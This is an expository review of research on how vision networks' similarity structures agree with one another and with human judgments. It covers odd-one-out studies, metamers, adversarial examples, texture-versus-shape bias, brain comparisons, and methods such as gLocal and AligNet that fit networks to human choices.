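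Training details can even prevent two copies of one network from learning the same similarity structure. In very small linear networks under ordinary training, the random starting weights determined the scale of the internal coordinates, much as in the recommender example. None of 48 pairs of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. With weight decay, which fixes the scale, pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. Larger image networks mostly agreed on neighbours even without weight decay.

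*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what they are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't show that networks represent the same thing. If dogs and leads always appear together, two networks may match perfectly even though one responds to dogs and the other to leads. The paper suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

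### What recurs across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for what networks have in common, which a single alignment score doesn't show. They gave 162 vision models 22,248 photographs from THINGS, 12 of each object, and calculated the similarities between the photographs at each model's second-to-last layer. They then broke each model's similarities down into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might have high weights for food and another for red things.

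To find which dimensions recur, the study paired the dimensions of every two models one to one and measured how well their weights matched, adjusting for chance. A dimension's *universality* is its average match across all the other models. The 8,100 dimensions scored between about 0 and 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically matched at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from identical across models.

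Online participants labelled a selection of the dimensions by looking at the 64 photographs with the highest weights on each. They could name no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% involved a kind of object or another shared meaning. The dimensions that the models most have in common therefore correspond to the sort of category that people have words for. But the dimensions peculiar to one model contributed just as much to its similarity structure as the universal ones did.

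Neither the type of architecture nor a larger ImageNet training set explained universality, which also had almost no correlation with a model's size (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). These results fit poorly with the hypothesis that more capable networks are more alike. The two studies may disagree because they used different models. Of Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models, 49 were small networks, nearly all trained on separate sets of realistic or synthetic images, so the trend they found may partly reflect unusual training data.

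Some of Mahner and colleagues' negative results are weak because the groups were small. One comparison of training methods used only ten models and found a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among 25 copies of one architecture, each trained on a different visual task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. The training task therefore seems to matter, even if it isn't the whole explanation.

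Mahner and colleagues also tested the dimensions on human odd-one-out choices. The more universal a model's dimensions were, the better it predicted the choices (correlation 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of choices on average and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing. Universality is therefore a useful sign of which models resemble people more, but even the more universal half beat guessing by only nine percentage points.

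### Agreement among networks and agreement with people

Even if networks converged completely, the similarity structure they shared could differ from that of humans. Suppose most photographs of huskies on the web show them in snow. Every network trained on those photographs might place huskies close to snowmobiles, while people would still group them with other dogs.

Close agreement within a group of models need not extend beyond it. In Koepke and colleagues' ImageNet test, two families of vision models had an RSA of about 0.82 with each other, but vision models matched language models far less well. People learn from different experience than either kind of model, including touch and movement, and for different purposes.

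Networks also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world. Many are trained on overlapping web data, with similar architectures and objectives. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, and that available hardware favours some designs over others. Part of any resemblance between networks and people may therefore come from which systems developers chose to build.

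## Where network similarity departs from human similarity

Even when networks closely resemble one another, their shared similarity structure may differ from people's. Some differences are a matter of degree. A network may place two photographs of giraffes further apart than people's ratings suggest, or give more weight to an object's colour and less to what it is for. Other differences are much starker. A network can give nearly the same representation to a photograph of a dog and a picture that looks like static to people, or very different representations to two photographs that people can hardly tell apart.

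### How often networks pick the same odd one out

The odd-one-out task measures differences of degree. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested a wide range of vision networks against an early release of the THINGS odd-one-out data, which contained 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. Because people disagree, no model could match more than about 67% of these choices.

Better image classifiers did not agree with people more. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its accuracy at matching human odd-one-out choices was only 0.10, and the number of weights made no difference either. ImageNet accuracy did predict performance well on triplets built from a standard grouping of categories instead of human choices, so the triplet format does not explain the weak correlation.

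The training loss mattered much more than the architecture. Scores differed substantially when the same architecture was trained with different losses, but were similar across architectures trained with the same loss, even when their ImageNet accuracies were far apart. The loss also mattered among networks that learn without labels by giving two altered versions of a photograph similar representations. Networks that also push the representations of different photographs apart agreed with people more than those that don't, although they did worse on ImageNet.

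The neural collapse that Papyan and colleagues described may explain why a network can be accurate without agreeing with human similarity judgements, since it pushes all the categories towards equal distances from one another as training continues.

Networks trained on captions, or on a labelled collection much larger than ImageNet, generally matched people better than networks trained on ImageNet alone. The advantage was clearest after the researchers had reweighted each network's coordinates to fit human choices. But the caption-trained networks all reached similar agreement with people, even though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind probably won't close the gap between networks and people. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs whose categories were chosen to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed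 with people less than ImageNet networks did.

These averages hide large differences between concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that their statistical model of human choices, VICE, predicted correctly, so that a perfect score was possible. They then grouped the triplets by the VICE dimension, out of 45, that best explained the choice. Networks represented food and animals well but did worse with sports equipment and royal objects, especially if they were trained only on ImageNet. The ranking of networks also varied by concept. Caption-trained networks were much better than most others on sports, yet among the worst on vehicles before any reweighting.

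### Appearance, meaning and culture

People group a crown with a throne because they know what both are for, even though the two don't look much alike. A network that relied mainly on appearance would not group them.

An earlier study by Mahner and colleagues (2025) gives some support for this. They had an image classifier make odd-one-out choices about THINGS photographs, then used the same kind of statistical model to recover the dimensions behind the network's choices and people's choices. The human dimensions mostly reflected meaning, while the network's mostly reflected visual properties. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to represent a clear category when the researchers looked at the highest-scoring photographs, but they still found substantial differences when they compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones.

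*Using drawings and deep neural networks to characterize the building blocks* compared five networks with human similarity judgments of two kinds of line drawing. For sketches of recognisable objects, the object's category explained most of the judgments, and the networks' representations added little. For abstract drawings, which have no category, the representations explained a significant part of the judgments that nothing else did. The best network in both cases was trained on images together with text descriptions. Networks therefore seem to predict how alike two things look to people better than how alike people consider them overall.

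Some of what the networks lack may not be visual. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, comments on experiments in which monkeys learned rules for sorting images. The monkeys could extend many rules to new images, including animate versus inanimate, but failed on categories that human culture defines. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Neither monkeys nor these networks have been taught what a crown is for. If this explains the trouble with royal objects, training on language might fix it, but a better visual system would not.

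### Similarity that changes with context

People also compare different features when the surrounding items change, as in Tversky's example of Russia, Cuba and Jamaica, but a vision network normally represents each photograph as one fixed point.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) built a model in which the similarity between images can change with context. One example uses photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. The dog is the odd one out if we focus on the cart, since carts and canoes are both vehicles, but the canoe is the odd one out if we focus on the horse. When people also saw a photograph of a deer, they chose the canoe.

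The model takes each photograph's representation from an existing network, applies a learned linear transformation and rescales the result to length one. Call this vector x. The similarity of photographs i and j in context c is

s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ.

If A_c is the identity matrix, this is the cosine similarity. Otherwise, A_c weights some directions more than others. The model computes A_c from the representation of the context photograph.

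Suppose there are two coordinates, one for animals and one for vehicles, with the dog at (1, 0), the canoe at (0, 1) and the horse and cart at (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity with the horse and cart is 0.6 for the dog and 0.8 for the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight of the animal coordinate and halves that of the vehicle coordinate, the weighted similarities are 1.2 for the dog and 0.4 for the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out.

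The human data came from a different task. People saw a query photograph surrounded by eight others and picked the two most like it. Born and colleagues turned each response into six triplets by combining the two chosen photographs with each of the six rejected ones. The query served as the context, and the rejected photograph counted as the correct odd one out. The table shows accuracy on new triplets for three of the six networks they started from. The "human-aligned" networks had already been fine-tuned on human similarity judgments.

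| Starting network | Original distances | One transformation for all contexts | Similarity depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (unlabelled images), human-aligned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP (captions), human-aligned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT (category labels), original | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |

Adding context improved accuracy by eight or nine percentage points in these three networks, and the other three also improved. Fine-tuning on fixed judgments had evidently missed information that context provides.

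The gain is weaker evidence for shifting similarity than it looks, because the query reveals part of the answer. The correct pair is always the two photographs that someone judged most like the query, so a model could compare each photograph with the query and keep the best two, without comparing the photographs with one another. The formula allows this. If c is the query's representation and A_c = ccᵀ, the score for a pair is (xᵢ · c)(xⱼ · c), which is highest for the two photographs most like the query, as long as the similarities are positive. This strategy would also solve the deer example, since a dog and a horse are both more like a deer than a canoe is. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their way of building triplets may have introduced regularities of its own. Comparing their model with this strategy would show how much of the gain comes from reweighting features.

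### Different images with the same representation

A screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light. The mixture is physically different from pure yellow light, but it excites the eye's three types of colour receptor in the same way, so people can't tell the two apart. Vision scientists call such pairs *metamers*.

In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers for neural networks of vision and hearing. For a vision network, the procedure has four steps:

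1. Choose a photograph x and a layer, and record the representation h(x).
2. Start a second image, z, as random noise.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels of z, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces ‖h(z) − h(x)‖².
4. When the two representations match closely, check that the network also puts z in the same class as x.

A network layer can give very different images the same representation. Suppose a layer receives three pixels and outputs the sum of the first two and the value of the third. The images (10, 0, 5) and (5, 5, 5) both produce (10, 5). Every later layer receives only those two numbers, so none of them can distinguish the two images.

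A network that recognises dogs has to ignore differences between dogs, so having metamers is not a fault. People ignore many differences too. If a network ignores the same ones, people should be able to recognise its metamers as the original object.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the metamers into categories. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from late layers were often completely unrecognisable, even though the network classified them just as it classified the original photographs. This happened in networks trained with and without labels. *Adversarial training*, which adds training images altered to mislead the network, made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural photographs.

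Other networks usually couldn't recognise a network's metamers either. The metamers they recognised best also tended to be the ones people recognised best. Much of what each network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network and not a requirement of the task. Mahner and colleagues' later survey of 162 vision models is consistent with this, because people found the dimensions peculiar to single models hardest to name.

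Metamers are a problem for any method that treats closeness in a late layer as a sign of familiarity. A detector based on nearest-neighbour similarity would score a metamer of a training photograph as highly familiar, even when people can't recognise it. But researchers find metamers by deliberately searching a huge space of possible pixel patterns. Metamers therefore show how badly a learned distance can fail, but can't be used to estimate how often it fails on photographs a camera might take.

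### Nearly identical images with different representations

The opposite failure is better known. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it.

Small changes can have large effects because an image contains so many numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of these numbers, each running from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each number changes by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.015. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but over such small changes they behave enough like one for an attacker to calculate which way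 to change each number.

Adversarial examples might exploit accidental irregularities in what a network has learned. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed instead that they exploit features that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. For a task with two classes, let the label y be 1 or −1, and let a feature f(x) be any number computed from an image x. The feature is *useful* if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive even when an opponent makes the worst small change allowed to each image. A furry outline might be robustly useful for recognising dogs, while a faint, fine-grained pattern common in photographs of dogs could be useful without being robustly useful.

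To test the idea, they altered small colour photographs from ten classes so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled the photographs with the network's wrong answers. An altered photograph of a dog might carry the label "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

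In a stricter version, every image took the label of the class after its own in a fixed list. A network that learned from the visible content would then give the next class's label to nearly every ordinary photograph and score close to zero. The new network scored 44%. It can only have learned from the tiny alterations, so these must contain features that also help to classify ordinary photographs.

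Published replies raised two main objections. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so at least some adversarial examples exploit accidents rather than predictive features. Eric Wallace argued that the new network may have learned to copy the old one from its mistakes, since training on another network's ordinary errors can also teach a network to classify some images correctly. The errors would still have to carry information about the classes, so his objection affects the interpretation of the result more than the result itself. The claim that many, though not all, adversarial examples exploit predictive features still holds.

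People are slightly sensitive to these changes too. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph contained no cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version altered to make networks classify it as a cat, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect is far smaller in people than in networks, but it suggests that both are sensitive to some of the same features.

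If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network can depart from human similarity because it has learned its task well. Photographs alone don't determine which predictive features to use, just as the green emeralds seen so far don't determine whether to expect the next ones to be green or grue. The choice also depends on the learner's biases, which differ between people and networks.

### Texture against shape

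The best-studied disagreement over features concerns texture and shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested convolutional networks, which build up an image from small overlapping patches. They used pictures in which the two cues conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with an elephant's skin, and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

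Shape bias can be measured with images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias was about 96%, while a standard ImageNet network's was 22%, so the network usually chose the texture. Retraining the network on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, where texture no longer helped to identify the object, raised its shape bias to 81%.

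Training on ordinary photographs does little to make a network prefer shape to texture. Geirhos and colleagues argue that local textures alone contain enough information to classify ImageNet's objects. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte also points out in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) that far more pixels carry texture than lie on an object's boundary. For example, a disc with a radius of 50 pixels covers about 7,850 pixels, but its edge is about 314 pixels long.

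The shape-bias formula is easy to misread because it leaves out answers that match neither cue. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports how often five leading networks gave such answers. On pictures with only an outline and a conflicting texture, the networks identified the shape on 35% of trials, the texture on 27%, and neither on the remaining 38%. Leaving out that 38% gives a shape bias of 35/62, or 56%, which looks fairly human. People identified the shape 87% of the time when asked for the shape, and the texture 56% of the time when asked for the texture. The tests weren't identical, because the networks weren't told which cue to attend to. Even so, people identified the shape more often than the networks identified either cue (62%), so the networks' main weakness in this test was in recognising shapes rather than in preferring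 textures.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) makes a stronger challenge by weakening one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. The researchers either blurred away fine texture or cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a three-by-three grid disrupts an object's overall shape, while shuffling a six-by-six grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A standard ImageNet network kept 80% of its original accuracy after the blur and 83% after the three-by-three shuffle, but only 28% after the six-by-six shuffle. People, who saw each image for a fifth of a second, kept 76% after the six-by-six shuffle.

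These findings contradict the result for the cat with elephant skin less directly than the title suggests. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, yet still perform adequately when texture is faint. The percentages also depend on how strongly the researchers suppressed each cue, and no common scale equates an amount of blurring with an amount of shuffling. The comparison with people avoids this problem because people and the network saw the same altered images. Local shape was the most important cue for both, but losing it hurt the network far more.

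### Silhouettes and more than 200 networks

The broadest recent test appeared in *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A third kind filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which preserved its details but destroyed the overall outline.

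No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever only the silhouette was available. This result agrees with the outline test and extends it to a much larger range of networks, so the weakness isn't limited to one family of designs.

The cause is less clear. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, describes the gap as structural and not a matter of data or scale. But the leading hypothesis Voss reports is that standard training on large image collections reinforces reliance on texture, which is partly a claim about data. Silhouettes are probably rare in those collections, whereas people see them in road signs, shadows and picture books. In Mayilvahanan and colleagues' experiment, removing almost all the drawings from CLIP's training data more than halved its accuracy on drawings. Similar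 experiments that added or removed silhouettes would show how much of the new gap comes from having too few of them in training.

### Comparing networks with brains

A network might organise objects as the brain's visual system does and still judge their similarity differently from people, because human judgments also depend on language and knowledge. To test whether a network resembles the visual system, researchers record how neurons respond to a set of images, fit a weighted sum of the network's units to predict each neuron's response, and check the predictions on new images.

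A network that predicts neurons well contains the information those neurons carry, but it may also contain information they don't. Suppose some neurons respond only to an object's size, while a network has one unit for size and another for the graininess of the background. The network predicts the neurons perfectly, but the neurons can't predict the graininess unit.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar (2026) tested prediction in both directions between network units and neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects. Networks predicted the neurons considerably better than the neurons predicted the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, so the imbalance isn't simply a product of the method. Networks that score well on the usual one-way test therefore contain many features that have no counterpart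 in the recorded neurons but still contribute to the network's distances.

As networks got better at recognising objects, they used to get better at predicting the responses of neurons in primates too. In recent years that trend has reversed, and some of the most accurate networks fit visual cortex worse than less accurate ones. One possible reason is that networks have matched or exceeded human accuracy by learning to use features that primates don't.

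Even a good fit may come from texture-like information that networks and the visual system share, rather than from shared object recognition. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) argues for this explanation, and a 2022 study by Jagadeesh and Gardner, described by Muttenthaler and colleagues, gives it some independent support. The study compared people's odd-one-out choices with similarities in networks and in brain activity. Both the networks and the brain activity distinguished objects of different categories, but neither distinguished natural images from synthetic scrambled ones. If parts of the visual system represent objects partly as textures, a network can match those parts closely and still differ from people's judgments, which also draw on later stages of processing.

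Predicting responses to a fixed set of images is also a fairly easy test. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading networks that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Differences between them emerged when researchers used each network to create images intended to control neurons' firing precisely, then showed the images to monkeys while recording from their brains. Like metamers, these images test a network's predictions on inputs that are missing from sets of photographs.

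### Prediction or explanation?

Some psychologists object to any ranking of networks by how well they predict brains or behaviour. They argue that a theory of vision should explain experiments in which researchers change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and fur appear together, so a network that responds only to fur could predict the responses of neurons that respond only to shape. Researchers could find this mismatch by testing the network on a single silhouette, which shows a cat's shape without its fur, but not by improving the network's score on the same photographs.

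Defenders reply that a network's architecture, data and loss can each express a different hypothesis about vision, so a failure may rule out one of these choices without ruling out networks as models of vision. They add that a theory of vision has to work on actual images, and that shared benchmarks let researchers compare competing models on equal terms. Benchmarks can also include controlled experiments, such as tests with silhouettes.

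The evidence on texture supports each side in part. Experiments with conflicting cues revealed a difference between networks and people that accuracy on photographs had hidden. Retraining on repainted photographs then showed that this difference depended partly on the data. Prediction scores on ordinary photographs would not have revealed either result, and the second required a network that researchers could retrain.

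### Are the gaps closing?

Several of the differences have become smaller. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which altered training images, adversarial training or larger datasets made networks rely less on texture. They also cite work in which networks trained on more data made errors more like people's.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that progress of this kind won't be enough for purely *feedforward* convolutional networks, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. In Kayyam's view, these networks rely on texture because of their architecture, and no amount of extra data will change that. Kayyam, who works for the chip company BrainChip, calls for new architectures that combine information from across the whole image.

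An experiment on contours counts against the strongest version of that claim. People can pick out a curve made of separate short lines among many distracting ones, and researchers have often assumed that this requires feedback from later stages of processing. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes a test of feedforward networks, which the researchers expected to fail and which at first did. Performance improved dramatically after the researchers changed one element of the training data and one of the architecture. In the new architecture, units in each successive layer respond to a larger part of the image, as they already do in AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Feedforward networks can therefore learn at least one human-like way of combining information across an image, if both the design and the data support it.

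Work on three-dimensional shapes also suggests that architecture affects how closely a network's behaviour resembles a person's. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes*, the researcher Fu describes removing parts of a network one at a time to find which made it more human-like. The critical part was hierarchical abstraction, which encourages a network to combine information across the whole shape.

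Joining up a contour is much easier than recognising a cat from its silhouette, and none of the 200 or so networks Kato and colleagues tested matched people at the harder task. A natural next experiment would be to take a network that recognises objects, make the two changes that worked for contours, and test it on the same 240 images.

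## Whether human-like similarity improves generalisation

In one network's representations, lizards lie close to some plants and fruits, because the photographs share colours, textures or backgrounds. If that network has to learn "animal" from a single photograph of a lizard, it may apply the word to a cactus before a horse. People group lizards with other animals, so giving the network a more human arrangement might help. The general argument runs as follows:

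1. Human similarity judgments reflect the differences that matter in the world.
2. A network whose distances match those judgments will treat new inputs accordingly, so what it learns about one item will carry over to the right others.
3. Moving a network's distances towards human judgments should therefore improve its accuracy on inputs unlike its training data.

Shepard supported the first premise by arguing that natural selection should have fitted psychological space to natural kinds. Most of the tests below also favour this premise, because they require networks to sort photographs of everyday objects into categories that people drew up. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) describes a case where the premise fails. A 16th-century alchemist knew his materials well but would learn little from watching a modern chemist's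 experiment, because he had the wrong idea of which substances are alike.

### Networks that already resemble people

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image classifiers with human similarity ratings of Peterson and colleagues' six sets of photographs. They also measured *few-shot learning*, here the ability to recognise 100 new categories after training on 1 to 80 examples of each. Their theory predicted a U-shaped relationship between agreement with the human ratings and few-shot learning, with the worst learning at moderate agreement.

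The theory imagines a teacher who tells a student about a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than a car?" Suppose that their ideas of similarity conflict on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then carries at most

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C. Compared with perfect agreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers when ε is 0.1 and 8.4 times as many when it is 0.3. At 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 the factor is 1.9 again, because a student who knows that most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them.

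The few-shot results and the accuracy on three difficult versions of ImageNet all had the predicted shape. One of these versions, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that most networks trained on ImageNet misclassify.

| Test set | Five most human-like networks | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
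| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect, since each group has only five networks and some are better classifiers. Across all 491 networks, with ordinary ImageNet accuracy held constant, the correlation between the U-shaped measure and accuracy on these tests was 0.17 to 0.24. For learning from one example, the measure explained about 20% of the variance, but it was less predictive for pictures of clothing and least predictive for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the rated photographs.

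The upturn on the left also supports the theory only weakly. The theorem puts the lowest point at chance agreement, but the analysis put it at the average network, which presumably agrees with people more often than chance. The BEiT family of networks combined very low agreement with high few-shot accuracy throughout, so something else about such families could produce the upturn. Comparing existing networks also doesn't show what would happen if someone made one of them more human-like.

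### Fitting the judgments without losing the neighbours

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* describes that intervention. The researchers left CLIP's weights alone and replaced each representation x with Wx + b, choosing W and b so that the new similarities predicted people's odd-one-out choices on THINGS. In a "naive" version, the only other constraint was a standard penalty on large values in W. The alternative, called *gLocal*, minimised

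The method chooses the matrix W that minimises (1 − α) × (misfit to human choices) + α × (change in each photograph's neighbours) + λ × (distance of W from a multiple of the identity matrix). A larger α gives more weight to preserving each photograph's neighbours and less to matching human choices. A larger λ keeps W closer to a transform that only rescales the original representation.

The neighbour term used ImageNet photographs and required no human judgments. The results for one large CLIP model were:

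| Representation | Agreement with human choices | Accuracy after five examples per class | Photographs that kept their nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 68% | 100% |
| Naive | 60% | 48% | 12% |
| gLocal | 60% | 70% | 76% |

The naive and gLocal versions match human choices equally well, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. This is a problem for the second premise, at least if "matching" means scoring high on tests of agreement with human choices.

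THINGS judgments mostly concern broad categories, because each object has only one photograph and the triplets are random, so people rarely have to compare two similar things. Suppose one coordinate separates dogs from lorries by 10 units and another separates poodles from schnauzers by 1. Shrinking the second coordinate a hundredfold has almost no effect on which of a poodle, a schnauzer and a lorry is the odd one out. But it leaves the breeds so close together that a classifier trained on five examples of each would be poor at telling them apart.

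gLocal helped most when a task depended on broad categories. In one test, a nearest-neighbour detector saw three of the five kinds of thing in a category and had to accept the other two as familiar while flagging everything else. Its AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87. Networks trained only on ImageNet gained on two few-shot tests with broad categories and hardly at all elsewhere. The researchers suspect that a linear transformation can rearrange only those concepts that a network already represents.

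They also fitted the transformation to deliberately wrong choices, replacing the odd one out that people had picked with a different one. This either left performance unchanged or reduced it substantially. The benefit therefore depends on the content of the human judgments, which supports the first premise for photographs of everyday objects.

### Ten million simulated judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, went further and retrained whole networks. Doing this directly on the THINGS choices usually made a network worse at learning ImageNet categories from one example than it had been originally. The choices cover only 1,854 photographs, and the networks overfitted them. The researchers therefore used a model of human judgments to produce more, in a procedure they call AligNet:

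1. They fitted a *teacher*. They took SigLIP, a large model trained on captions, and learned a linear transformation of its representations from the THINGS choices, again with a penalty for distorting the original space. The target for each triplet was an estimate of how people's choices would divide, instead of one person's answer. The teacher's agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a ceiling of 66.7%.
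2. They generated judgments. They sorted ImageNet's training photographs into clusters using the teacher's representations, and drew ten million triplets with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. For each triplet they recorded the probability the teacher gave to each pair being the most similar.
3. They retrained *student* networks to reproduce those probabilities, with a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting values.

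The probability of a pair with similarity S is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three pairs. Similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, so a student also learns which of the two rejected pairs was more similar.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the student networks against new odd-one-out choices, collected from 473 people at three levels of difficulty. The table shows agreement with the majority choice for two networks of the same size: a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

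| Triplet | One person with the others | Classifier, before and after | DINOv2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 61.9% | 36.1% → 67.7% | 57.4% → 68.6% |
| Three images from one category | 65.9% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 57.7% → 62.2% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% | 88.7% → 94.0% | 89.7% → 93.5% |

The networks can exceed the human score because they approximate the average of many people's judgements, and each person departs from that average in some cases. The improvement was largest for broad comparisons, where the original classifier was barely better than guessing.

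Performance on other tasks improved too. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Every network also did better on all four BREEDS tests, in which a network might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds. On ImageNet-A, the average gain was 5.6 percentage points.

Gains were much smaller when the difficulty came from the image itself. They averaged 1.8 points on corrupted photographs and 1.4 on renditions, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger network, still improved on most of the few-shot and BREEDS tests, but retraining had a negligible or harmful effect on the ImageNet variants. This kind of retraining may help less as the starting networks improve.

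### What the human judgments contributed

When the study appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that addressing these discrepancies between models and human knowledge "improves their robustness and ability to generalize". However, a control experiment in the preprint showed that most of the few-shot gain came from imitating a large caption-trained model. The researchers repeated the procedure with the same teacher but without fitting it to human choices, and its students still got most of the improvement in one-example learning. Fitting the teacher to human choices gave better results in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but statistically significant advantage.

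The human data had a much larger effect on the similarity structure. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of photographs on which the two versions of one student disagreed most, and asked 49 people how similar the contents were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the human-fitted version and −0.12 with the version trained from the unadjusted teacher. The latter seemed to separate photographs of the same thing by superficial properties such as colour or style.

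The BREEDS results are indirect evidence on whether human-like similarity improves generalisation. Even the original SigLIP teacher improved after retraining on the simulated judgments, and that gain can't have come from learning from a stronger model. But the teacher was also trained further on ImageNet photographs, from which BREEDS is built, and this could explain the gain.

Another result suggests that BREEDS tests something unusually close to what networks learn from the judgments. A network trained from random weights on only the simulated judgments matched the pre-trained students on two of the four BREEDS tests. On one-example ImageNet classification, it reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. BREEDS groups ImageNet's categories using a hierarchy that people wrote, so a network that has learned how people group things has an advantage. The gain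 on BREEDS is therefore a real improvement in extending human categories, which is a narrower ability than handling unfamiliar inputs in general.

### Different judgments help with different tasks

In 2024 Sundaram and colleagues studied which tasks benefit from human-like similarity, using a different kind of judgment. They used 20,000 triplets from the NIGHTS dataset, each containing a reference image and two synthetic variations of it. People chose the variation that looked more like the reference. All three images show roughly the same kind of thing, so the choice depends on pose, layout, colour or the number of objects.

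Fine-tuning on these choices improved object counting in 35 of 36 comparisons, and depth estimation in 27 of 36. It also made networks better at finding a particular item of clothing in a large collection. But it generally made them worse at classifying natural photographs, particularly when categories differed only in fine details. Training for longer reduced the benefit. Performance on the clothing task started to decline after about 1,000 steps.

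When the researchers replaced the NIGHTS triplets with the same number of THINGS triplets, performance on counting and clothing got worse overall. Triplets built from small distortions such as blur made little difference. NIGHTS probably improved counting because many of its triplets vary the number of objects, which doesn't affect the choices in THINGS. People judge similarity by many standards, and a network benefits from training on the standard that suits its task.

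The order of training may also matter. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) trained CLIP's image network on the human choices in NIGHTS before training it on any captions. After ordinary training on captioned images, the model did better across 29 classification tests and two retrieval tests, without fine-tuning. The advantage on ImageNet appeared only after about 15 passes through the captioned data. This order avoids the damage that naive fitting did to CLIP, because the network learns its fine distinctions afterwards.

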